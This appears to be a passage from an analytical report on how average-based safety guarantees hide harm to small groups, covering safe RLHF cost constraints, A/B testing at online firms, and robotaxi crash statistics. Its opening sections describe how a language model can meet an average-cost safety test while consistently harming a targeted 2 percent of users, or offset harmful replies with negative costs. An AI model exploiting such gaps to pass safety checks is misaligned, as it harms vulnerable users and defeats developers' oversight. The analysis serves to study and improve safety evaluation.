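Because approval can't reveal this kind of harm, a developer needs a separate score for it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combine such a score with a Seldonian test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on paid raters who compare two replies to the same prompt. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, asks them to compare the replies once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The helpfulness comparisons train a *reward model*, and the harmfulness comparisons train a *cost model*, which gives each reply a cost C such that:

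P(raters find reply 1 more harmful than reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

A difference of 2 in cost therefore means that raters would call the costlier reply more harmful about 88 percent of the time. The constraint, with a limit τ and an error probability δ, is:

P( average cost of the new model's replies ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Candidate selection maximizes the reward subject to a stricter version of this limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost because a model can look safer on its training prompts than it is. The safety test then uses a t-test on held-out prompts to compute its upper bound on the average cost.

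Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. An OpenAI model compared the Llama version's replies to 100 new prompts with those of a Safe RLHF version. It rated the new method's reply more helpful for 55 prompts and less helpful for 30, and less harmful for 46 and more harmful for 29. The rest were ties.

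With δ = 0.1, none of 30 trials on the smallest model produced a model whose average cost exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4 percent of the time, but these trials were not fully independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In a single run at each of five cost limits, the new method met every limit, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

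The limit is hard to interpret because the comparisons determine only differences in cost. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that even with these terms, a reply labelled safe can get a positive cost because it is slightly worse than another safe reply. Chittepu and colleagues' published algorithm also mistakenly compares the bound with zero whatever τ is, so the proof works only for τ = 0. Subtracting τ from each cost would fix this.

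### A safety constraint that is itself an average

The cost in this constraint is an average over all prompts. To see what that allows, replace the learned score with a simple scale on which a harmless reply costs 0 and a fully harmful one costs 1. Suppose the model harms the gameable 2 percent of users every time and nobody else, and each user sends one prompt. The average cost is:

0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

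With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, the number that Chittepu and colleagues held out, the upper confidence bound is about 0.023, so this model easily passes a limit of 0.05. A separate test on the 80 prompts from gameable users would reject the model because their average cost is 1, but the developer would need to know which prompts those were.

The learned score can hide even more harm, because safe replies can have negative costs that offset the harmful ones. If 98 percent of replies had a cost of −1, the other 2 percent could each have a cost of 49 before the average rose above zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and describes a model that met a limit on average cost although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. The paper proposes counting every negative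 cost as zero. Two replies with costs of −10 and 5 then average 2.5 instead of −2.5, and the average can be zero only if no reply is unsafe.

In their experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe replies, while training on the ordinary average did not. But it helps with the 2 percent only if the limit is exactly zero. Costs on the scale from 0 to 1 are never negative, so there are none to remove, and the average stays at 0.02, below a limit of 0.05. Also, no finite test can certify that a limit of zero is met. Even if all 4,000 test replies were harmless, the developer could conclude with 90 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.06 percent of replies are harmful.

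*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that compares the whole range of a model's costs with that of a reference model, such as the model before this training. The goal is *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means that at every rank, from the mildest reply to the most harmful, the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's. Suppose 10 percent of the reference model's replies have a cost of 0.3, 2 percent of the new model's replies have a cost of 1, and all other replies have a cost of 0. The average falls from 0.03 to 0.02, but the new model fails the comparison because its worst replies are more harmful.

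The constraint used in training is weaker than this because it adds up the improvements over all ranks and ignores the ranks where costs rise. The new model in the example could therefore satisfy it, though putting more weight on the most harmful replies would make it harder for that model to do so. In tests on unfamiliar prompts, the method produced less harmful replies than Safe RLHF, but it offers no Seldonian guarantee.

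Even a test for full dominance would not detect targeting. A reference model that gives harmful replies to a random 2 percent of prompts can have the same distribution of costs as a model that always gives them to gameable users and never to anyone else. A developer can distinguish the two only by comparing the replies that different people receive. The study by Jiang and colleagues does this with matched messages, so nobody has to know in advance which customers are vulnerable, but the method covers only the weaknesses that the researchers thought to vary.

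## Randomized experiments on live services

Tests with simulated customers can show what a system is capable of, but not how a new version affects real users. Online companies measure that effect with an *A/B test*. They randomly assign each user to the current version or the new one, then compare the average of some metric, such as visits or purchases, between the two groups. Since some users get the new version, the company doesn't have to reweight old logs.

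### Launching on the mean

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a rule for deciding whether to launch a product change. The company chooses success metrics it hopes to raise and guardrail metrics it doesn't want to damage. It launches the change if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly *non-inferior*, meaning that the data rule out a fall larger than a set tolerance.

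Suppose the bank uses clicks per visitor as a guardrail, with a tolerance of 0.01, and shows each version to 100,000 visitors. If clicks per visitor have a standard deviation of 0.5, the one-sided 95 percent margin on the difference is about 0.004. The old version gets 0.200 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.198, so the true fall is unlikely to exceed 0.006. The new version passes because this is within the tolerance.

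This is a guarantee on the average, with ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so it permits the same hidden losses. A company could add a guardrail for each named group. These guardrails would work like the group floors in a Seldonian test and would need just as many records per group.

### LinkedIn's inequality index

LinkedIn looks for uneven effects without naming groups in advance. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, compare the two versions by their Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For n users with metric values x₁ to xₙ, it is:

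A = 1 − ( (1/n)·Σ xᵢ^(1−ε) )^(1/(1−ε)) / ( (1/n)·Σ xᵢ ), for ε ≠ 1

The index is zero if all users have the same value and rises as the values become more unequal. Suppose one user visits nine times a month and another once. With ε = 0.5, the numerator is ((√9 + √1)/2)² = 4 and the average is 5, so A = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. A decision-maker with this ε would consider these ten visits worth as much as eight visits split equally between the two users.

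The parameter ε expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. When ε is zero, only the total counts. To find a person's ε, Saint-Jacques and colleagues ask them to imagine running a company with a million weekly sessions, 95 percent of which come from half the users, and to say how many sessions they would give up to bring the split to 70/30. By the formula, someone who would accept a total as low as 749,000 sessions has an ε of 0.5, and someone who would accept no fewer than 910,000 has an ε of about 0.2.

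LinkedIn interprets a rise of 0.01 in the index to mean that a person with the chosen ε would rather give up 1 percent of sessions than launch the feature. The 1 percent figure is approximate. If the index starts at 0.20, total sessions would have to grow by about 1.3 percent to offset the rise.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the index to every experiment LinkedIn had run over the past year, which they count only as "thousands". Each month, a team reviewed the experiments with the largest effects in either direction and met their owners, who often had not intended any effect on inequality. The paper describes these changes:

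| Change | Inequality | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting job seekers within minutes of a new posting | fell | Helped people whose contacts would not have told them |
| One or two notifications in a new member's first week | fell | Helped those most likely to leave |
| Bundling notifications | fell | Mainly affected the most engaged members |
| Faster pages and a better low-bandwidth app | fell | Helped people with slow devices or connections |
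| Promoting one feature | rose | Not stated |

On average, the promotion had no negative effect on other parts of the site, but it increased inequality in engagement, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. The job alerts increased engagement more among poorly connected members than among well-connected ones. LinkedIn multiplied the published effects by a random number to keep their true sizes confidential.

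### What the index misses

The index compares two distributions without tracking each user's position in them. Suppose half the users have a value of 90 and the other half 110, and a new version swaps the two groups' values. The average and the index both stay the same, although half the users lose 20. The index also stays the same if everyone loses 10 percent.

Reviewers also can't tell from a change in the index whether anyone fell below the baseline. The index rises if well-connected members gain 10 percent and everyone else gains 1 percent, and it can fall just because the most engaged members visit less. Reviewers can compare countries, or compare well-connected members with poorly connected ones, to find out which groups account for a change, but they do this only after the index has flagged an experiment.

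The index can also be insensitive to a large loss for a small group. In the earlier example, 95 percent of users go from 100 to 102 and the rest fall to 80. With ε = 0.5, the index rises from zero to only 0.0006, which is far too little to offset the 0.9 percent rise in the average. A decision-maker would need an ε above 5 to reject the new version. Values that high are unusable for visits, because when ε is 1 or more, a single user with no visits raises the index to its maximum of 1.

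Finally, an experiment may cover only part of the site. Suppose it leaves out the least engaged members and helps moderately engaged members catch up with the most engaged ones. Inequality falls among participants, but both groups may end up further ahead of the members left out. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate how a full launch would change inequality across the whole site.

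### Searching for the group that lost

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, searches for groups with unusual effects directly. The danger is false alarms. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, simulated 30 groups with no real effect, and separate tests at the 5 percent level flagged three of them. One of their remedies, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the groups' p-values from smallest to largest and flags the first k groups, where k is the largest number that satisfies:

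k-th smallest p-value ≤ q·k / (number of groups)

With 200 countries and q = 0.2, flagging ten countries requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.01. If the countries' tests are independent, on average at most 20 percent of the flagged countries will be false alarms.

In one live test, this procedure separated English-speaking countries, where the effect was below average, from countries where it was above average. The team then realised that the new layout favoured non-English content and suppressed good content in English. But the procedure compares each country's effect with the average, not with zero, so a flagged country may have gained less than others without losing anything. Xie and colleagues also mention a minor feature adjustment that raised an engagement metric in some countries and lowered it in others, but don't name the countries or give the effect sizes.

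In a field experiment in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 entrepreneurs for five months and gave a random subset a business assistant built on GPT-4 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. The assistant made entrepreneurs who had been performing poorly before the experiment do nearly 10 percent worse, and it may have made strong performers do over 15 percent better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but chose to act on different parts of it. A company that blocks a launch only when it detects an average loss would have launched this assistant.

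*Price floors and employer preferences* (Horton, 2025) reports a live experiment in which an online labour market imposed minimum hourly wages on randomly chosen firms that were posting jobs. The average wage of the workers they hired rose substantially, but the firms hired somewhat less, bought far fewer hours and chose more productive workers. The average rose partly because different workers were hired. If a firm hires a worker who charges $5 an hour instead of one who charges $2, the average wage of hired workers rises even though nobody got a raise, and the $2 worker is no longer included in it. According to *The Minimum Wage in an Online Job Market* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), a commentary on the experiment, hiring shifted from Bangladeshi to US workers. The platform later set a minimum of $3 an hour for all jobs, which hardly changed overall hiring but had a big effect on the lowest-paid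 workers.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that access to a language model improved participants' average performance on a technical task, but those who were bad at getting and checking answers gained little or even did worse. This was a study exercise, not a live service.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. One trial, with 100,000 participants, showed no average change in behaviour. The researchers then split participants by how often they visited, whether they posted and whether they had seen offensive comments, and found no strong evidence that the average hid opposite effects in different groups. The smallest of these groups had 18,231 people, so a loss in a much smaller group could have gone unnoticed.

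Live experiments that report the size of both a rise in the average and a loss for a named group are hard to find. Companies have little reason to publish them. They treat effect sizes as confidential, as LinkedIn does, and evidence that a profitable launch hurt a group could invite complaints or lawsuits. Some features that raise the average but hurt a group never launch, like the promotion that LinkedIn cancelled. In other cases the harm probably goes unnoticed because the group is too small for a reliable test, or because nobody recorded who belongs to it.

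### When one user's version affects another

Interference between users can bias a standard A/B test in either direction.

*Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian, 2026) gives the example of a travel site that tests a discount on Hotel A. Suppose Hotels A and B would each get 50 bookings without the discount, and the discount moves ten of them from B to A. The test shows 60 bookings with the discount and 40 without, even though the total hasn't changed. The analyst counts Hotel B's ten lost bookings as evidence in favour of the discount.

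On a social network, interference often makes a real gain look smaller than it is. If a new feature leads people to share more videos, some of the recipients will be in the control group and may start sharing more too, which raises the control group's average.

An ordinary test can also entirely miss effects on the other side of a market. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, consider a new ranking of posts on LinkedIn. If the company assigns viewers individually, about half of every creator's audience gets the new ranking. All creators then have roughly the same mix of viewers, so the test would show no effect on creators whatever the true effect is. A test would likewise miss effects on the residents of the side street in the earlier example, because drivers from both groups use their street.

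### Assigning whole clusters

One solution is to assign connected users together. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, did this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters, based on who shares with, messages or follows whom, while limiting each cluster's size. They then tested the same changes to the sharing menu and video ranking in two parallel experiments, one that assigned users individually and one that assigned whole clusters:

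| Result | Individual users | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that stayed in the sender's group | 49.7% | 90.4% |
| Change in number of shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |
| Change in users who shared | +5.0% | +14.8% |
| Change in users who sent messages | +1.9% | +5.0% |
| Change in seven-day retention | +0.05% | +0.13% |

The first row counts only shares sent to someone in either group of the experiment. The smaller retention gain is statistically significant according to the paper's table but insignificant according to its text.

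In simulations where Min and colleagues knew the true effect, cluster assignment removed 87 to 89 percent of the bias. The true effect on the real platform is unknown, and the test there still leaves out many of the people affected. More than half of all sharing crossed cluster boundaries, and since the experiments covered only 2 percent of users, most people who received those shares were probably in neither the treatment nor the control group. The metrics also don't measure whether recipients wanted more shared videos.

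Cluster tests are less precise because they have fewer independent units. After 28 days, the simple estimate of the retention effect was 0.17 percent, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.66. Min and colleagues narrowed the interval to 0.001 to 0.244 by subtracting the part of the outcome that users' earlier behaviour predicted.

### Measuring both sides of a market

Su and Yan build their clusters around creators. They assign each creator to a group at random, then place each viewer in the group whose creators that viewer interacts with most. At first, 30 percent of creators' audience, weighted by past views, falls outside the creator's group. Their algorithm then removes the creators who cause the most overlap, reassigns their viewers and repeats. After five rounds, the share is 17.5 percent, and 1.83 million of the 2.21 million creators remain. Dropping every creator with more than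 20 percent of their audience outside their group would leave only 339,000 creators and barely reduce the overlap.

Su and Yan also correct for the remaining overlap. Suppose 80 percent of treated creators' viewers get the new ranking, and so do 20 percent of control creators' viewers. The observed difference then reflects only 60 percent of the true effect, so they divide it by 0.6. This assumes that each additional viewer with the new ranking has the same effect on the creator.

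In a 14-day live test, a ranking meant to increase feedback to creators significantly improved their retention and activity. In a one-week test, a related ranking for job seekers significantly benefited job postings. Su and Yan don't give the size of either effect.

Another design randomizes buyers and sellers separately. As *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* (2026) and *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explain, this produces four kinds of buyer-seller pair. Suppose the new feature works only when both sides have it, and average spending per pair is:

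| | Seller without feature | Seller with feature |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer without feature | 10 | 10.5 |
| Buyer with feature | 9 | 13 |

Pairs with the feature on both sides spend 3 more than pairs with it on neither side. That difference is the sum of a direct effect of 3.5, a spillover of −1 from the buyer's side and a spillover of +0.5 from the seller's side. The −1 is a loss to sellers without the feature when their customers have it, which an ordinary test of buyers would not measure separately. The calculation assumes that a pair's outcome depends only on whether its buyer and its seller have the feature.

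Neither approach suits price tests if shoppers object to different prices for the same item. Habibi and colleagues mention that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, announced the end of such tests in December 2025 after public criticism. Their design gives everyone the same prices but puts the items with changed prices at the top of some users' lists and at the bottom of others'. It reduced bias in simulations built on Expedia hotel searches, but they have not reported a live test.

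### The case for ignoring interference

Johari, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Interference Matter?*, argue that a company that only has to decide whether to launch a change may do better with the ordinary test. They model a lodging site with a limited number of listings and consider changes that push customers' chance of booking in the same direction however many listings are free, as a simpler checkout page might.

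If a change of this kind has no effect on total bookings, it can't have changed the chance of booking, because there are no opposite effects to cancel out. The two groups then get equivalent versions, and the ordinary test gives a false alarm at its normal rate of about 5 percent.

If the change has an effect, the ordinary test exaggerates it, since customers with the better version take listings that the others could have booked. This makes the effect easier to detect. Unbiased estimates vary far more, and their variance grows exponentially with the size of the market. Johari and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias can make the launch decision worse, although a company that needs to know the size of the effect still has to correct for it.

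The Kuaishou results partly support this view. The bias was in the opposite direction, but both experiments found a significant increase in sharing, so either would have justified a launch.

The argument doesn't hold when a change has opposite effects in different conditions. For example, if a ride service lowers prices when many drivers are free and raises them when few are, the ordinary test can perform arbitrarily worse than a corrected one. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) show in *Price Experimentation* that interference can even reverse the sign of the estimate, so a profitable price change may appear to lose money.

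The argument also concerns only total bookings. The lodging model treats all listings as identical, so it can't represent a launch that increases total bookings but reduces them for one kind of host. For LinkedIn's creators, the ordinary test would give the company no basis for a decision, because it would show no effect on them even if the new ranking halved their audience.

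## Who bears the crash risk of automated vehicles

Under road safety's no-worse-than-baseline standard, which engineers call a *positive risk balance*, an automated vehicle should cause no more harm per mile than human drivers do. Unlike the bank's click count, a crash total includes third parties, so an injured pedestrian counts as much as an injured passenger. But the total can fall while the risk to pedestrians rises.

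### The German standard and current law

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister set up, gave the standard its best-known wording. It said the state should license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. A list of the commission's key findings published by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, makes the stronger claim that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers.

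The commission considered people outside the car. One of its rules says that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. This rule is about unavoidable accidents, so it limits what developers may program a car to do in an emergency but not how often cars hit pedestrians.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving takes a similar approach. It gives human life the highest priority and forbids a system to weigh lives by personal characteristics when some harm is unavoidable. The EU's 2022 approval rules for automated driving systems come closer to an average guarantee. They treat a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful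 and competent" human drivers and make the roads safer overall. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes some careless and incompetent driving.

US federal oversight works mainly through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but they don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even an average crash rate unless a company chooses to publish its mileage.

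The EU wording combines the risks to occupants and other road users into one overall level, so a gain for occupants can offset a loss for pedestrians. FERSI's *Safety through automation* (2019), a position paper from European road-safety institutes, sets a stricter condition that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists must also benefit from automation, which amounts to a floor for each of these groups.

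### How a lower total can hide a transfer of risk

Suppose automated cars changed the number of injuries per 100 million miles like this:

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Total injuries fall by 30 percent, so the risk balance is positive, but injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise by 50 percent. Most of those pedestrians and cyclists don't benefit from the ride.

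In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen accept a positive risk balance as one requirement but argue that carmakers must also avoid transferring risk onto vulnerable populations, avoid negligent driving by the computer, follow industry safety standards and address questions of equity. These requirements are separate, so doing better than required on one can't make up for failing another, just as a human driver who runs a red light can't cite years of careful driving as a defence.

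In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in part that human drivers used to handle everything that net risk leaves out. They point out that existing safety standards assume human supervision and concentrate on hazards that engineers have already identified. A car without a driver also has to deal with situations that nobody listed.

Koopman also objects that "safer than a human driver" doesn't specify which human. According to slides by Koopman (2024), alcohol or other impaired driving is involved in 28 percent of US road deaths, and a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old. If impaired drivers cover only a tiny share of all miles, the death rate per mile with unimpaired drivers is about 72 percent of the average for all drivers. A robotaxi that matched the average would kill about 39 percent more people per mile than unimpaired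 drivers.

Whether automated cars have actually shifted risk onto people outside them is a question for crash data.

### Waymo's figures by type of road user

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, publishes the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Its newest figures, announced on September 24 (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark is the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, or 841 fewer.

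Waymo also breaks the injury crashes down by who else was involved. The rates and intervals below follow from its published counts. The intervals treat the benchmark as exact, so they include only the uncertainty from Waymo's own small numbers of crashes:

| Injury crashes involving | Human benchmark | Waymo | Rates per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 0.34 vs 0.03 | 93% (84–97%) |
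| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 0.24 vs 0.03 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 0.16 vs 0.03 | 82% (63–92%) |

Waymo marks all three reductions as statistically significant, and each is at least as large as the reduction for injury crashes overall. These road users were involved in about 20 percent of the injury crashes in the benchmark but about 13 percent of Waymo's, whereas a transfer of risk onto them would have raised their share.

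The smallest improvement is in rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 in the benchmark, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. On these figures, people in cars involved in rear-end collisions have benefited, though less than pedestrians.

Waymo wrote this comparison itself, although its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. An earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found significant reductions in crash rates for the same three groups over 56.7 million miles.

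The figures cover only surface streets, not freeways. They also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't count such cars as involved. For example, if a cyclist swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a parked car, the crash would not be counted. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

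The categories also don't separate children from adults. Even if they did, there might be too few crashes involving children to test separately, for the same reason that margins widen in small groups. When no crashes are observed, the 95 percent interval still extends to about 3.7 crashes. A group that accounts for less than 4 percent of the 93 pedestrian crashes in the benchmark therefore couldn't show a significant reduction even if Waymo never hurt anyone in that group.

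### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of robotaxis and human drivers for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that most people would ignore. To make the comparison fairer, the three researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two of them had to agree.

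They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. For people outside cars, the numbers are tiny:

| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists is 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but it is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. For all three groups together, Waymo had five crashes and human drivers would have had about nine, which is still too few to rule out an increase. With so few crashes, the results also depend heavily on the team's judgement about which incidents people would report. If the team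 had counted four more pedestrian incidents, the pedestrian rate would have gone from a quarter of the human rate to slightly above it.

Waymo's human benchmark has three to five times as many crashes per mile with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as the human data used by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which by itself raises the benchmark by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are sensible, and the second accounts for robotaxis spending much of their time on busy streets, while the IIHS figures cover whole urban areas.

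A rough check is to compare Waymo's injury crashes over 271.3 million miles with the much lower human rates in the IIHS study. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo because it drops both adjustments. Waymo's rate for pedestrians is still 69 percent lower, a statistically significant difference. Its rates for cyclists and motorcyclists are 34 and 42 percent lower, but these differences are not significant. The evidence that pedestrians are safer is therefore strong, while the result for cyclists depends more on how well Waymo's adjustments describe the streets it uses.

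Both comparisons rely on crash reports that Waymo files and mileage that Waymo publishes, and Waymo's page quotes an IIHS research officer under the heading of research partners. Only the judgement about which crashes count and the choice of human data are independent.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also studied insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. According to Waymo, its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles overall, and 90 percent fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The second comparison partly answers Koopman's question about which human drivers to use as the baseline, since newer cars have better safety features. Third-party claims come from the people who would suffer if Waymo shifted risk onto people outside its cars, though the data leave out anyone who never filed a claim.

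### Empty cars and the drivers behind them

A robotaxi without a passenger has nobody inside to injure. This lowers the injury total without making the car any safer for people outside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate, so the study needs no mileage and can include companies that don't publish it. About half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. In the crashes that Jang compared, the share with an injury was:

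| | Share with an injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars, empty | 14% |
| Driverless cars, occupied | 44% |
| Human drivers | 66% |

For all driverless crashes, the share was 28 percent. Leaving out the empty cars shrinks the gap with human drivers by about 42 percent. Occupied and empty cars may also drive at different times and on different routes, so this reduction may not be due only to having a passenger.

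Empty cars have no occupants to injure, so injury counts overstate how much gentler the crashes are. This can't explain the pedestrian figures, because the injured person in those crashes is usually outside the car. Waymo also notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 percent, as much as injury crashes did.

Automated vehicles may also shift risk onto the drivers behind them. A driverless car that brakes abruptly may avoid hitting someone in front but get hit from behind. Jang finds that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. The imbalance could arise because driverless cars brake in ways that cause crashes, because they are unusually good at avoiding the vehicle ahead, or both.

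Crash rates help separate these explanations. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the car ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often. The interval for the second figure runs from a 65 percent decrease to a 3 percent increase. Drivers who follow a robotaxi have benefited less than the people in front of it, but there is no sign that they are worse off than they would be behind a human driver.

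These results apply to Waymo. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Autonomous Vehicle International notes that Cruise had used its own data to claim that its cars were dramatically safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues could not compare Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers, because only Waymo publishes the mileage they needed.

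### Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus turns on its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to a media report (Michigan Public, 2025), rather than crash data.

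The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses and found more cases. The count rose as Waymo tried to fix the problem:

- The district documented 19 illegal passes in a letter to NHTSA. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district on November 5 that it was dealing with the problem through software updates.
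- Waymo updated the software again on November 17 and said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).
- By December 11, the district had recorded 20 cases, as Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports. Waymo had notified NHTSA the day before of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.
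- By late January 2026, there were 23 cases. Education Week (2026) reports that violations had continued after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on January 23.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented case, from January 12. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did, then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. This failure involved a human error, so updating the driving software alone might not have prevented it.

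There was no crash on January 12, and none of these accounts mentions an injury in the other 22 cases. Outside the bus cases, Teoh and colleagues mention a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

An illegal pass that hits nobody adds nothing to the crash rate, so the rate doesn't show this hazard. Even a few injuries would hardly have changed the total. By Waymo's figures, its cars have had nearly 60 fewer injury crashes in Austin than human drivers would have had over the same 21 million miles. If one in ten of the 23 illegal passes had injured a child, there would have been two or three injuries, and the risk balance would still have been strongly positive.

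The district could see the problem because it had its own record of what happened to the children. But its count doesn't show how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly, so it can't establish whether they now do better than human drivers. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus. The count does show that the failure recurred after two attempts to fix it. Unlike one driver's carelessness, a software fault of this kind can affect thousands of cars at once.

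### The cost of waiting

The main reply to Koopman and Widen is that caution also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the US research organisation RAND that compared deploying a system only slightly better than human drivers with waiting years for a much better one, and found that earlier deployment could prevent more harm. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, likewise complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

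Waymo's figures imply 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than average human drivers have, and the IIHS study implies 1.2 fewer. If a regulator held back 100 million miles of automated driving this safe and average human drivers covered that distance instead, there would be roughly 120 to 310 more injury crashes.

This argument is strong when every group gains, as the Waymo data suggest pedestrians do, but weaker when risk moves from one group to another. In the invented example above, each 100 million miles of delay would mean 40 more injuries to people in vehicles and 10 fewer to pedestrians and cyclists. Going ahead would reduce total injuries, but it would put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk for a benefit that goes to others.

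Smart Cities Dive quotes the head of the same association as calling for these technologies to be judged by data over millions of miles, not by overreactions to "a single viral video". That is good advice for estimating an average, but in the school-bus case a video prompted an investigation into a recurring fault that millions of miles of crash data had not revealed.

Regulators also have options between full deployment and none. The Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused. By Waymo's own figures for the city, every million miles shifted to human drivers during those hours would bring about 2.7 more injury crashes. Children at bus stops would also still have to rely on human drivers to stop. The IIHS study adds little evidence here because it covers only about half a million Waymo miles in Austin,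 over which Waymo had no injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 0.8.

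## Case reports from chatbots and AI agents

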